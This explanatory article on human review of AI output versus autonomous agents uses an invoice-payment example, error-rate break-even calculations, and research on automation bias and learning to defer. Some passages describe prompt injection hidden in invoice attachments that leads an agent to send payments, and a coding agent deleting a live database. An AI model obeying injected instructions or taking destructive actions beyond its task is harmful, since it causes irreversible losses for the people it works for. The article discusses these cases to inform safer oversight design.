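# Human validation of AI-generated output as an alternative to full automation in software systems

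## How software with human validation differs from an autonomous agent

Many programs now contain a large language model, an AI system that produces text, code or data in response to instructions. A program can act on the model's output immediately, or it can include a validation step, where the output has no effect until a person accepts, edits or rejects it. An autonomous agent is at the opposite extreme from software with a validation step. It is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal without a person checking each result.

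The AI's capability does not determine which design to use. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision about how much a system should run without user involvement. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a weak one can run unattended on a simple, narrow task. It therefore makes sense to compare the two designs using the same model.

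### One task, built twice

A company might receive a few hundred supplier invoices a month as email attachments. For each one, someone has to find the supplier in the company's records, enter the amount, due date and bank account, and pay.

In the version with human validation, the model reads the attachment and fills in a draft payment, which goes into a queue. An accounts clerk opens the draft beside the original invoice, compares the two, corrects any errors and approves the payment. Ordinary program code, with no AI in it, sends the money only after the clerk has approved it.

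In the agent version, the model receives the goal of paying suppliers on time and a set of tools, which are functions it can call to open the mailbox, search the supplier records, create a supplier or send a payment. It reads the invoice, looks up the supplier, decides whether anything is wrong and pays. The clerk learns of the payment afterwards from a log or a bank statement.

Suppose the model reads an invoice for $1,840.00 as $18,400. Both versions use the same model, so this mistake will occur equally often in each, but they differ in what happens afterward.

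Microsoft's Payables Agent, a feature of the business software Business Central, is close to the first version. Despite its name, it is mostly software with a validation step. It monitors a mailbox for invoices and, according to Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview (preview)*, shows drafts to supervisors, who ideally make few or no corrections before approval and posting. It stops when it cannot identify a supplier or classify an invoice line, and Microsoft requires human approval for riskier steps, such as creating a new supplier record. Work continues after the reviewer selects "Confirm".

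### What the designer has to settle

A validation step needs a unit of review, which is what the person judges at one time. For invoices, it could be a single field, a whole invoice or a batch of forty payments. A small unit is easy to compare with its source, but it requires more clicks and hides errors that only show across items. For example, an invoice that a supplier has sent twice looks correct both times. Microsoft keeps the whole draft as the unit and highlights the fields that most need attention. In programming, the usual unit is the pull request, a set of proposed code changes that a developer or an AI submits for review before it joins the main code. The invoice agent has no unit of review for individual payments, though a manager might look at a monthly total or a sample.

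The two versions also differ in when an error takes effect. In the clerk's version, a misread amount is only a wrong number in a draft until the clerk accepts it, after which it does the same harm as in the agent version. The agent's misreading takes effect within seconds and can also corrupt later work. If the agent fails to recognise a supplier's new trading name and creates a second record, next month's invoice may match the wrong record even though the model read every character correctly. Feng and colleagues warn that errors can compound this way in agents that run without user intervention. They also describe cases where the material is so complex that a user who steps in adds errors the agent would have avoided.

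Software with a validation step almost has to keep the state of the work in a database, including which invoices have arrived, which have drafts and which await a decision, because a draft may wait overnight. The clerk can then go home, a colleague can take over, and a server restart loses nothing. But a draft can go out of date while it waits, for example if the supplier sends a credit note, so the software should run its checks again when the clerk approves the draft. An agent, by contrast, can carry much of its state in its context window, the text that the model works from at a given moment. If the agent crashes halfway through a payment run, its replacement must check records outside the model to find out which payments have already gone to the bank, or it will pay some suppliers twice.

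The biggest difference is in permissions. The drafting model needs to read a mailbox and write drafts, but it needs no access to the bank. The agent also needs access to the bank and probably the right to create suppliers, and anyone can send it an invoice. An attacker can use prompt injection, hiding text in an attachment that the model then treats as an instruction. This can make the agent send a payment, whereas the drafting model can only produce a bad draft, which the clerk may or may not spot. Broad permissions can also cause damage without an attacker. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) attributes the deletion of a live database by Replit's coding agent in July 2025 to a configuration that gave the agent write access to live resources during a development task.

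A user can discard a draft with one click, but recovering a payment requires a phone call to the supplier, and perhaps a lawyer if the account belonged to a fraudster. The agent's designer has to build in some reversibility by other means, such as a daily cap, a delay of a few hours before the bank releases the money, or a fixed list of accounts that the agent can pay. Feng and colleagues leave the user of a fully autonomous agent only an emergency off-switch, which can stop further payments but can't reverse one already made.

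Both versions need a log. In the clerk's version, it should store the AI's original draft, every change, and who accepted the invoice and when. A manager can then see what the clerk corrected, but finding the errors the clerk let through requires auditing a sample of accepted invoices. In the agent version, the log is also the main way to discover mistakes, so it has to include what the agent read and which tools it called. Microsoft gives its agent a separate user identity, and a timeline for each task distinguishes the agent's steps from people's. A provenance label, which shows whether a person or an AI produced the work, can give a reviewer the same information.

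Finally, suppose the clerk goes on holiday. With a validation step, invoices that nobody approves go unpaid, which prevents wrong payments but may lead suppliers to charge late fees or stop delivering. The designer therefore needs to provide reminders, a deputy, and a rule for what happens at the deadline. Passing the invoice to a manager preserves the validation step, whereas paying it automatically reduces that step to a chance to object. The agent version does not normally need the clerk, so the absence matters only when the agent gets stuck, for example on an expired password, and must wait, skip the invoice or try something else.

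### Judging an output, a plan or a single action

The clerk reviews a finished output beside its source document and can see any error before it takes effect. This makes review easier, but many tasks do not allow it because the agent has to act to make progress. For those tasks, designers give the person something other than a finished output to review.

One option is for a person to validate the agent's plan. The agent might propose to pay the 43 invoices due by Friday, skip those without a purchase order and create records for two new suppliers. A clerk can read this in a minute and may well question the two new suppliers. But approving the plan does not check its execution. The clerk cannot catch the misread $1,840, because the agent has not read that invoice yet.

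A person can instead validate a single action. Before the agent acts, the software shows a permission prompt, which might ask whether to send $18,400 to the account ending 0417. The prompt comes at the right time, just before the action takes effect, but it often lacks context, since the person sees the invoice only if the designer included it. Prompts also pile up. Wang and colleagues note that one request to reorganise a program's login code can trigger dozens of them, one for each file change, command or outside call. Usage records are needed to determine how often people reject a plan or a command.

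An agent can show its plan without waiting for the user to review it. Feng and colleagues run the same research request through several designs. In one, the user edits the agent's plan directly; in another, the user describes the changes and the agent rewrites the plan. In a third, the agent displays the plan for transparency and proceeds with the work. The wording of a question also matters. Their more autonomous agent picks a format for the final report and asks the user to confirm it, while a less autonomous one would ask what the user wants from the report. Confirming a choice is easier than specifying one, and users probably give it less thought.

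### Settings between the extremes

Most real systems sit somewhere in the middle, and some let the position vary. One that its developers have described in detail is Pegasus AI Studio, a research platform on which coding agents write, run and repair large scientific computations on shared computers. Thareja, Rynge and colleagues (2026), in *Pegasus AI Studio*, describe three settings:

- At *assist*, the agent answers questions and proposes changes, and the user applies them.
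- At *approve*, the agent makes changes and runs commands itself, but some of them need the user's confirmation first.
- At *autopilot*, the agent acts without confirmation.

The default setting is *approve*, which makes only some actions wait for a person's approval. Reading logs and documentation never needs approval, and neither do edits inside the user's own project folders. Writing anywhere else in the user's home directory always needs approval, because such a write could change the agent's own permission settings. Submitting a computation to the shared machines also always needs approval, even if the user has switched off confirmation for routine commands. The setting therefore applies to kinds of action more than to the system as a whole. A payments version of *approve* would let the AI read, match and draft freely, but would hold every payment and every new supplier record for approval.

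In one case, a computation to reconstruct the image of the black hole M87 failed twice because three of its four software packages had not built properly. With the user's approval, the agent rebuilt them, fixed three further problems and resubmitted the job. All 55 parts of the third run succeeded less than an hour after the first failure, and the user had typed two messages. Thareja and colleagues chose this case themselves, and the platform's users have so far been mostly its developers and close collaborators, so the case shows that the arrangement can work but provides little evidence of how often it does. They have not put any of the actions that wait for approval on *autopilot*, because they first want evidence that the agent carries out a given kind of action reliably without correction. To collect it, the software asks the user after a failed run and its rerun whether the assistant's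 suggestion fixed the problem. They had no answers to report yet.

The agent runs under the user's own account rather than a separate identity, which was Microsoft's choice. It can therefore never do anything the user could not do, but the scheduler records the agent's jobs as the user's. A separate identity makes it easier to tell the two apart, but somebody then has to decide what that identity may do.

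Feng and colleagues divide the range more finely, by the role left to the user. The invoice examples in the last column are illustrations.

| User's role | What the user does | In the invoice software |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Directs the work and calls on the agent for help | The clerk enters the invoice and has the AI suggest an account code |
| Collaborator | Shares planning and work, and can take over at any time | The clerk handles new suppliers while the agent drafts the rest |
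| Consultant | Gives preferences and feedback while the agent leads | The agent prepares the payment run and consults the clerk about disputed bills |
| Approver | Clears obstacles and signs off consequential actions | The agent pays, but holds anything above a set amount |
| Observer | Watches the logs and has an off-switch | The agent pays everything |

The clerk who approves every draft does not fit neatly into any row. The AI does nearly all the work, as it does for an approver, but nothing takes effect without the clerk, just as nothing does without an operator. The scale measures who leads the work, whereas a validation step sets a condition for the work to take effect. A designer can combine that step with several of these roles.

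Commercial agents keep people involved in some way. Wang and colleagues reviewed the public documentation of 21 production agent systems as of April 2026 and found runtime approval in 15, configurable limits on what the agent can reach in 16, and written policies in 14. The counts cover available features, whether or not users leave them on. Limits and policies set beforehand are not validation steps, because nobody reviews the particular action.

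### How a human check can fail

A validation step guarantees that a person responds, but not that the person checks the output. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion, or to rely on the absence of an alert, instead of checking for oneself. It produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the person follows wrong advice. For example, a clerk approves a draft that shows $18,400 even though the invoice beside it shows $1,840.00. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem because the system raised no alarm. For example, the software highlights two doubtful fields, and the clerk checks only those and misses the wrong bank account in a third. Highlighting that saves effort can therefore also draw attention away from an error. In a 1997 review of how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance "misuse" and linked it to failures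 of monitoring and to biased decisions. Workload and the reliability of the automation were among the factors they listed.

Review fatigue is the decline in the quality of a person's checking as they review more items or answer more prompts. A clerk who compares every digit at nine in the morning may be looking only at the total by the 150th invoice. A programmer reads the first five permission prompts, then presses "yes" to the next thirty without reading them. Unlike automation bias, which can affect even the first item, fatigue develops only after many. The two are hard to separate in a tired reviewer who has seen the AI get the last hundred items right.

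Researchers have tested several interface features as countermeasures. One is cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they see the AI's answer. For example, the clerk has to type the total from the invoice before the software shows the AI's figure.

Two rates describe how well a reviewer performs. The catch rate is the share of wrong AI outputs that the reviewer identifies as wrong. The false-correction rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly rejects or changes. If a clerk reviews 200 drafts, 10 of which contain an error, and spots 7 of those 10, the catch rate is 70%. If the clerk also wrongly rejects or changes 4 of the 190 correct drafts, the false-correction rate is about 2%. The second rate is easy to forget because people tend to think a review can only remove errors.

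The performance of a person working with AI can be compared with two baselines. Augmentation means that the pair does better than the person alone, while synergy means that it does better than either the person or the AI alone. Suppose a clerk working alone gets 4% of invoices wrong, the AI alone gets 1% wrong, and the clerk reviewing the AI's drafts gets 2% wrong. This is augmentation without synergy, and if accuracy were the only concern, the company would do better to let the AI process the invoices alone.

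### Where the ideas come from

Engineers met these problems in chemical plants and cockpits long before language models existed. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, *Automatica*, 1983), the classic paper on the subject, starts from a designer who thinks human operators are unreliable and automates whatever is possible. The operator still has to do the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and also has to monitor the machine.

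People are bad at prolonged monitoring. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making operators keep a log does not fix this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators' skills also fade without use, yet they have to take over when something has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. They also lack a picture of the current state when they take over. In manually run plants, operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an emergency leaves no time for that.

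Practice cannot solve a more basic problem. The company installed the computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, yet the operator must judge whether those decisions are acceptable. Bainbridge calls this an impossible task.

A person who watches an agent pay invoices, with a log and an off-switch, is in nearly the position Bainbridge describes. A clerk who checks an AI's draft against the invoice is better off, because the payment waits for the check and comparing two documents takes less skill than judging what the company ought to pay. But this holds only for facts that the invoice settles, which don't include whether the price is fair or whether the supplier did the work. If the company relies on the AI because it judges such things better than the clerk, the clerk again has the impossible task of checking judgements that are better than their own.

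Bainbridge's remedies include alarms for rare events, a short period of hands-on control in each shift, and automatic systems that fail obviously. She did not conclude that plants should automate less across the board. Where a person must check a computer's decisions in detail, she wanted the computer to make them by methods and at a speed the person can follow, even if this made it somewhat less efficient.

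The idea of grading automation comes from the same field. Sheridan and Verplank drew up a ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea vehicles. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) extended the scale by grading four functions separately: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. The two invoice programs can have the same level of automation in the first three functions and differ only in the fourth. The ten-level scale also covers what happens when the clerk is on holiday and doesn't respond. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion only if the person approves, so an unanswered suggestion goes no further. At level six, it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the suggestion within a limited time.

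The scales are still in use. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's own agents by risk, places the old ten levels at the start of this history and uses Feng and colleagues' five user roles to measure autonomy. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists rival scales that grade an agent by its task performance or by its own role rather than the user's, so "level 3" may mean different things in different documents.

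In *Software Is Changing (Again)*, a talk to students in San Francisco in June 2025, Andrej Karpathy, formerly director of AI at Tesla, said that people now cooperate with AI systems. Usually the AI generates and people verify, and he said it helps to make that loop run as fast as possible (Karpathy, 2025). He gave two ways to do this. The first is to make checking quicker with a visual interface, such as a code editor that marks additions in green and deletions in red and lets the user accept or reject them with a keystroke. The second is to keep the AI "on the leash" by working in small pieces, because even when a change of 1,000 lines arrives instantly, the bottleneck is still the person who must make sure it introduces no bugs. He also wanted products to have an "autonomy slider", which lets users choose how much the AI does. In the code editor Cursor, for example, a user can let the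 AI complete a line, change a selected passage, change a file, or work across the whole project.

The talk gives advice based on experience and includes no measurements. A faster loop is an improvement only if reviewers still catch the same share of errors, but a keystroke that accepts changes quickly also makes it easy to accept them unread. The pressure on reviewers has grown since the talk. In June 2026 Willison quoted Karpathy on working software that increasingly comes "out on a tap", though in the same remark Karpathy also mentioned using AI to make one's test suite ten times larger, and tests can check code without waiting for a person.

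Morris (2026), in *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops*, treats the bottleneck as a reason to move the person from "in the loop" to "on the loop". A person in the loop who dislikes an agent's output fixes the output, while a person on the loop changes the instructions and automatic checks that produced it. The clerk who finds $18,400 in a draft can correct the draft, or can have the software reject any invoice whose total does not equal the sum of its lines. That rule will stop the same misreading on every later invoice where the lines and the total disagree, even if the clerk is not paying attention, but it will not stop an invoice that adds up correctly and comes from a supplier who never delivered anything.

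## Calculating when a human check reduces errors

A clerk who reviews AI drafts corrects some errors and introduces a few others. Four quantities determine whether the invoices end up better than the AI left them:

- p, the share of AI outputs that are wrong
- d, the catch rate
- r, the share of caught errors that the reviewer repairs correctly
- f, the false-correction rate, which here is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer makes wrong

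The reviewer repairs a share dr of the wrong outputs, so p(1 − dr) of all outputs stay wrong. The other 1 − p were correct, and the reviewer spoils a share f of those. The error rate after review is therefore

p(1 − dr) + (1 − p)f

Without review, the error rate is p. Review lowers it only if the reviewer repairs more outputs than they spoil, that is, if pdr > (1 − p)f. Review therefore helps only when p exceeds the break-even point, f/(dr + f).

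Suppose the clerk catches 60% of the errors, repairs 90% of those, and spoils 2% of the correct drafts. If the AI gets 10% of 1,000 invoices wrong, the clerk repairs 54 of the 100 errors but spoils 18 of the 900 correct drafts, so the total falls from 100 errors to 64. If the AI gets only 2% wrong, the clerk repairs about 11 of the 20 errors but spoils about 20 of the 980 correct drafts, so the total rises from 20 to about 29. At these rates, the check reduces errors only if the AI's error rate is above 0.02/0.56, or about 3.6%.

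| AI outputs that are wrong | Errors per 1,000 without review | Errors per 1,000 after review |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 64 |
| 5% | 50 | 42 |
| 3.6% | 36 | 36 |
| 2% | 20 | 29 |
| 0.5% | 5 | 22 |

The 60%, 90% and 2% are illustrative, though experiments have measured catch rates for several kinds of work. The calculation assumes that every output is either right or wrong and that all errors matter equally. If a clerk rejects a correct draft and then enters the same figures by hand, they have wasted time but not created an error, so this does not count towards f.

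The most doubtful assumption is that d, r and f stay the same whatever p is. In experiments, people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. If the clerk's catch rate fell to 40%, the break-even point would rise from 3.6% to 5.3%.

A company can estimate these rates for its own reviewers. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes recording whether a reviewer corrected an AI error, accepted one, changed a correct output, or passed on a case they could not settle. An independent audit has to supply the correct answers.

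The detection rate and the correction rate matter equally in the formula because only their product, dr, appears. A second layer of review can change this. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a US food-assistance programme in which an AI flags likely payment errors and people correct them. When reviewers looked only at flagged cases, lowering either rate from its usual 80% left 17 jurisdictions meeting their error target. When unflagged cases could also go to ordinary review, 25 met it with the lower detection rate and 24 with the lower correction rate. Ordinary review could catch errors that the AI missed, but nobody rechecked flagged cases that a person had failed to fix.

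### What changes as the AI improves

Successive rows of the table show that when a company upgrades the AI and keeps the same clerk, total errors fall, but a growing share of them comes from the clerk. At a 0.5% AI error rate, review more than quadruples the number of errors.

For review to keep reducing errors, the false-correction rate has to fall along with the AI's error rate. Even a clerk who caught and repaired every error would make the results worse if they spoiled 2% of correct drafts and the AI's error rate was below about 2%. With d and r unchanged, the false-correction rate must be below 1.1% for review to help when the AI gets 2% wrong, and below 0.27% when it gets 0.5% wrong. Software can help lower this rate, for example by asking for confirmation when a clerk's change means the total no longer matches the invoice lines.

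Reviewers can also adjust how long they check. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) analyses a worker who chooses the checking time that minimises total loss, measured in minutes. Lijo leaves out false corrections and assumes that each extra minute of checking is less likely to turn up an error than the minute before. In one example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it counts as a loss of 600. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong.

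Above that threshold, Lijo's worker checks each draft until the remaining risk has fallen to 0.85%, so the final error rate is the same whether the AI started at 2% or 20%. Each tenfold fall in the AI's error rate saves about 12 minutes of checking, but the final error rate falls only if the AI's own rate drops below the threshold.

This result requires the worker to know the AI's true error rate. A worker who believes the rate is a tenth of its true value saves about 12 minutes per task on checking but loses 33.5 minutes overall once missed errors are counted (provided the true rate is above about 8.5%). Lijo tested over-trust on an AI reviewer that checked briefs against company filings. When its instructions understated the error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it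 was given the true rate. People may respond differently, since they don't usually follow a stated error rate so literally.

Before a company stops checking AI-generated drafts, it must audit enough of them to show that the error rate is acceptably low. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.85%, it must audit 352 drafts in a row without finding an error. Lonkar calculates that a limit of 0.1% would take about 2,995. Both figures assume that errors are independent. Invoices that share a supplier's template tend to be right or wrong together, so a sample with many of them provides less evidence than a sample of the same size with independent errors.

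### Adding the cost of errors and reviews

If each error causes a loss L, a review is worth its cost when L[pdr − (1 − p)f] exceeds that cost. The bracketed term is the average number of errors a review removes minus the average number it adds.

Suppose a review takes two minutes and costs $1. With the clerk from the table and a 10% AI error rate, each review removes 0.036 errors on average, so it pays for itself if an error costs more than about $28. At a 5% error rate, an error has to cost more than $125. Below the break-even point of 3.6%, review adds more errors than it removes, so it loses more money as the cost of an error rises.

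That last result assumes that the clerk's errors cost as much as the AI's, so it may seem wrong to anyone who has worked in accounts, where people check large payments because the stakes are high. Suppose an AI error sends money to the wrong bank account and costs $5,000, while a false correction delays a payment and costs $50. At a 2% AI error rate, errors in 1,000 unreviewed invoices would cost $100,000. After review, about 9 AI errors and 20 false corrections would remain, costing about $47,000, and the reviews would cost another $1,000. The number of errors would rise from 20 to 29, but the company would save about $52,000. With these stakes, review pays for itself whenever the AI's error rate is above about 0.07%.

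A clerk's errors can also cost more than the AI's. If the AI's typical error is a wrong account code that costs $5 to fix, and the clerk sometimes mistypes an amount, which costs $500, review loses money even when the AI is wrong 10% of the time. In that case, the software could let the clerk change the account code but not the amount.

### Sending only doubtful or high-stakes items to a person

Reviewing only the doubtful outputs can reduce errors even when reviewing everything would increase them. Suppose the AI gets 20 of 1,000 invoices wrong, and its confidence scores pick out 100 doubtful ones that contain 12 of those errors. If the clerk reviews only these 100, about 5.5 of the 12 errors remain and the clerk introduces errors into about 2 correct drafts. With the 8 errors among the other 900 invoices, the total is about 15, compared with 20 if the clerk reviews nothing and 29 if the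 clerk reviews everything. Selective review helps here because the doubtful invoices have a 12% error rate, well above break-even. If the confidence scores were no better than random selection, the total would be about 21.

The theory behind this calculation predates language models. According to *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026), research on the trade-off between errors and rejections goes back to a 1970 paper by Chow. Under Chow's reject option, a classifier answers only if its best answer is likely enough to be right. If the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.1 for a rejection, the classifier should reject every case where its confidence is below 90%.

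Lonkar's rule for financial documents also accounts for the reviewer's mistakes. A person should review a field if the probability that it is correct is below 1 − e − c/L, where e is the error rate that remains after review, c is the cost of a review and L is the loss from an error. If 2% of reviewed fields are still wrong and a review costs $1, a field where an error costs $100 needs review below 97% confidence. If an error costs $20, the threshold drops to 93%, so a single threshold for every field is a poor choice. The rule treats the remaining error rate as fixed, which suits a reviewer who reads the field afresh, but one who starts from the AI's value will probably leave more errors in the fields that the AI gets wrong most often.

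Chow's rule applies the same penalty to every rejection, even though a person may be good at some cases and bad at others. Learning to defer accounts for this difference. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) train a classifier that predicts an answer together with a "rejector" that decides whether the classifier or the expert should handle the case. If the only aim is to minimize errors, the system should keep the AI's answer when it is at least as likely to be right as the expert's. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) proves this rule for any number of experts. For example, if the AI's reading of a smudged figure is 70% likely to be right and the clerk's is only 60% likely, the system should keep the AI's reading. If the AI's answer on a disputed bill is 95% likely to be right, but a clerk who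 knows the supplier is right 99% of the time, the system should pass the bill to the clerk.

The expert's reliability may also change over time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) replaces the fixed chance that the expert is right with one that varies, so the AI might hand a case to the expert at nine in the morning but decide the same case itself at five in the afternoon. In all these versions of learning to defer, the expert's answer replaces the AI's. In a validation step, however, the clerk usually sees the AI's draft first, which can influence the clerk's judgement, so accuracy rates measured on people working alone may not apply.

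These calculations rely on confidence scores that track real errors. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) explains that Chow's rule assumes complete knowledge of the relevant probabilities, and that Fumera and colleagues later found it performs poorly when the estimates are far off. Language models' confidence is often too high. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents halfway through long tasks reported an average confidence of 77%, but only 31% of the tasks succeeded. A more capable model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate model was not the one whose confidence best matched its results.

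The effect of overconfidence depends on how the software uses the scores. If a team always reviews the least confident 10% of items, only the ranking matters, so an AI that overstates every score by the same amount will still send the right items to review. If the software instead sends only items that score below a fixed threshold, such as 97%, the same AI will send too few.

*Pinocchio* (2026) provides an example from financial question answering. Its scoring method labelled 30% of answers reliable, of which 95.3% were correct, and 59% unreliable, of which only 12.1% were correct. If reviewers had checked the lowest-scoring half of the answers, they would have seen 83% of the errors. With the catch and repair rates from the invoice example, they would fix 54% of those, or about 45% of all errors. The answers labelled reliable had a 4.7% error rate, which is above the 3.6% break-even point.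 The example clerk could reduce it slightly, to about 4.1%, though that might not be worth the price.

Reviewing a less risky item can remove more errors if the reviewer is more likely to fix it. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) distinguishes an item's risk from the value of reviewing it, and credits a review queue with a repair only if rules set in advance allow it. Suppose one answer has a 40% chance of being wrong, but a reviewer would fix the error only 5% of the time. Another has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the reviewer would fix the error 80% of the time. Ignoring false corrections, reviewing the second answer removes four times as many errors on average. Companies route work by risk, as Meta does with code changes.

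### Errors that fool both the AI and the reviewer

The error rates of an AI and a human checker can be multiplied only if their errors are independent. If the AI gets 10% of invoices wrong and a clerk working alone gets 5% wrong, independence would mean that both are wrong on 0.5%. But a faded or ambiguous invoice is hard for both, so the real figure is probably higher.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If the two error rates are a and b, and the correlation between the errors is ρ, the share of cases where both are wrong is

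ab + ρ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

With error rates of 10% and 5%, the AI and the clerk could both be wrong on as many as 5% of invoices, if the AI also gets wrong every invoice that the clerk does. That is ten times the 0.5% expected if their errors were independent. Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.25 between the answers of pairs of language models judging false claims. At that correlation, the clerk and the AI would both be wrong on about 2.1% of invoices, roughly four times the independent figure.

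Those measurements come from pairs of AIs. A person's errors may differ more from an AI's. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a comparison on 2,133 medical cases in which the errors of physicians and models differed more than the errors of different models did. But different kinds of reasoning do not guarantee independent errors. The paper also cites a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran a million tests on each of 27 independently written versions of a program. The versions failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

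Amoei and colleagues want hospitals to measure how often clinicians and an AI are wrong on the same cases before adopting it. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 80, only the model in 60, and both in 15. If their errors were independent, they would share about 7, so the overlap is about twice as large as expected. The clinician is right on 60 of the model's 75 errors, a catch rate of 80%. Someone who knew only the clinician's overall accuracy would have expected 90.5%.

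The d in the break-even formula therefore has to be measured on errors the AI actually makes. A test that plants random typing mistakes in invoices will probably overestimate d, since AI errors often look plausible.

Adding a second reviewer has the same problem. If two reviewers each catch 60% of errors independently, together they miss 40% of 40%, or 16%. But if a quarter of the errors are invisible to anyone looking at the draft, and each reviewer independently catches 80% of the rest, each still catches 60% overall, but together they miss 28%. The second reviewer could also spoil work that the first left alone.

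### Errors that compound over many steps

An agent that takes 50 steps, each with a 99% chance of success, has about a 60% chance (0.99^50) of getting them all right. At 69 steps, the chance falls below half. This calculation assumes that every step is equally reliable, that errors are independent, that the agent never corrects an error, and that any one error ruins the task.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant failure rate fitted agents' results on 170 research and engineering tasks reasonably well. Ord measured each task by how long it takes a person. If an agent succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks, a constant failure rate implies that it succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 20 minutes, and 99% of the time only on tasks of less than a minute. Newer agents than those in the data can handle much longer tasks, but the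 relationship between length and reliability could still hold for them.

More recent evidence is mixed. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 connected software tasks. Multiplying the success rates for the individual tasks predicted that 41% of the 20-task chains would succeed, but 74% did. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which did not recheck every intermediate result. Wan and colleagues also think failures cluster in certain chains, because a model that handles the early tasks in a given setting tends to handle the later ones. By contrast, *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, which is worse than multiplication assumes. The power formula is a reasonable starting point, but a company needs success rates for whole chains or runs before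 relying on it.

A 1% error rate per step is below the example clerk's break-even point, so having the clerk review every step would raise it to 2.4% and reduce the chance of completing all 50 steps correctly from 61% to 29%. A single check by the same clerk at the end would start from a 39% error rate and raise the success rate to about 81%. That figure is optimistic because a long piece of work is harder to check and repair than a single step. The 29% figure is probably too pessimistic, since an agent that is refused a harmless command can often find another way. Even so, the comparison shows that adding checkpoints can increase errors.

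Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, worked out where to put human checks in an agent's work to save the most time. They first watched eight people supervise agents. When a result looked wrong, people typically went back through the steps to find the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid everything from there. Frequent checks take time even when nothing is wrong, but with fewer checks, people have more steps to search for the mistake and the agent has more work to redo.

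The method uses the probability of success at each step and the time needed to confirm, search and redo. It works backwards from the end of the task, finding the best next checkpoint from each position. In a five-step example with success rates of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%, a user who has confirmed step 1 should check again after steps 2 and 3, and then wait until step 5.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method with 48 people who supervised simulated agents doing online shopping, image editing and a cooking game. The average time per task fell from 265 seconds with a single check at the end to 229 seconds with the scheduled checks, a 13.5% reduction, and 81% of participants preferred the scheduled checks. The scheduled checks reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early and by 2% when it came in the middle, but increased the time by 4.5% when the error came late.

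Errors may usually occur early. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had an AI annotate 95 failed agent runs and found that the original fault typically occurred 18% of the way through, long before the failure became visible. This supports checking early, for instance when the agent has a plan and has taken its first few steps.

The schedule minimises time and assumes that users always recognise a wrong result when they look at it. In the eight-person study, participants missed an error in 5 of 40 trials. Nearly every trial in the main experiment contained an error, so participants had good reason to stay alert. Zhou and colleagues also suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is, because redoing a step cannot restore a deleted file or reverse a payment.

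### Queues

Human review delays the work. Suppose a clerk can complete six reviews an hour. If four drafts arrive per hour, the average draft takes 30 minutes from arrival to the end of its review. At 5.5 drafts an hour, it takes two hours, and at 5.9 it takes ten hours.

These figures come from a standard formula that divides one hour by the difference between the hourly review and arrival rates to get the average time. The formula assumes one clerk who never speeds up, drafts that arrive at random, review times that vary widely around their average (an exponential distribution), and a queue that has run long enough to stabilize. If every review took exactly ten minutes, the average at 5.5 arrivals an hour would fall from two hours to about 65 minutes, which means that much of the delay comes from the occasional draft that takes very long to review.

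AI can make task times more variable. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) compares manual tasks that take about an hour each with AI drafts that take half an hour to review but sometimes return later for long repairs. The AI route needs less human time, averaging 0.85 hours per task, but it produces longer waits than manual work until arrivals exceed about 0.76 tasks an hour, because a few long repairs delay everything behind them. Above that rate, the manual team is so close to capacity that the AI route's lower average time matters more.

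A busy reviewer also has a reason to check less, since every minute spent on one draft delays the others. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, reviewers should examine any draft with at least an 11% risk of error. When risky drafts become more common, the queue grows and the best threshold rises to 33%, so even alert, careful reviewers let through drafts with a 25% chance of being wrong. A catch rate measured in a quiet period may therefore be too high for a busy one.

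Selective review shortens the queue. Cutting arrivals from 5.5 to 4 an hour removes about a quarter of the reviews and three quarters of the delay. A more cautious selection rule lengthens the queue because it sends more cases to review. In *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026), combining a language model with other evidence raised the share of its errors that went to a person from about 68% to 87%. For one of the models, it also raised the share of all cases needing review from 49% to 79%. If seven cases arrived each hour and the clerk could review six, the average time for a reviewed case would rise from about 24 minutes to two hours.

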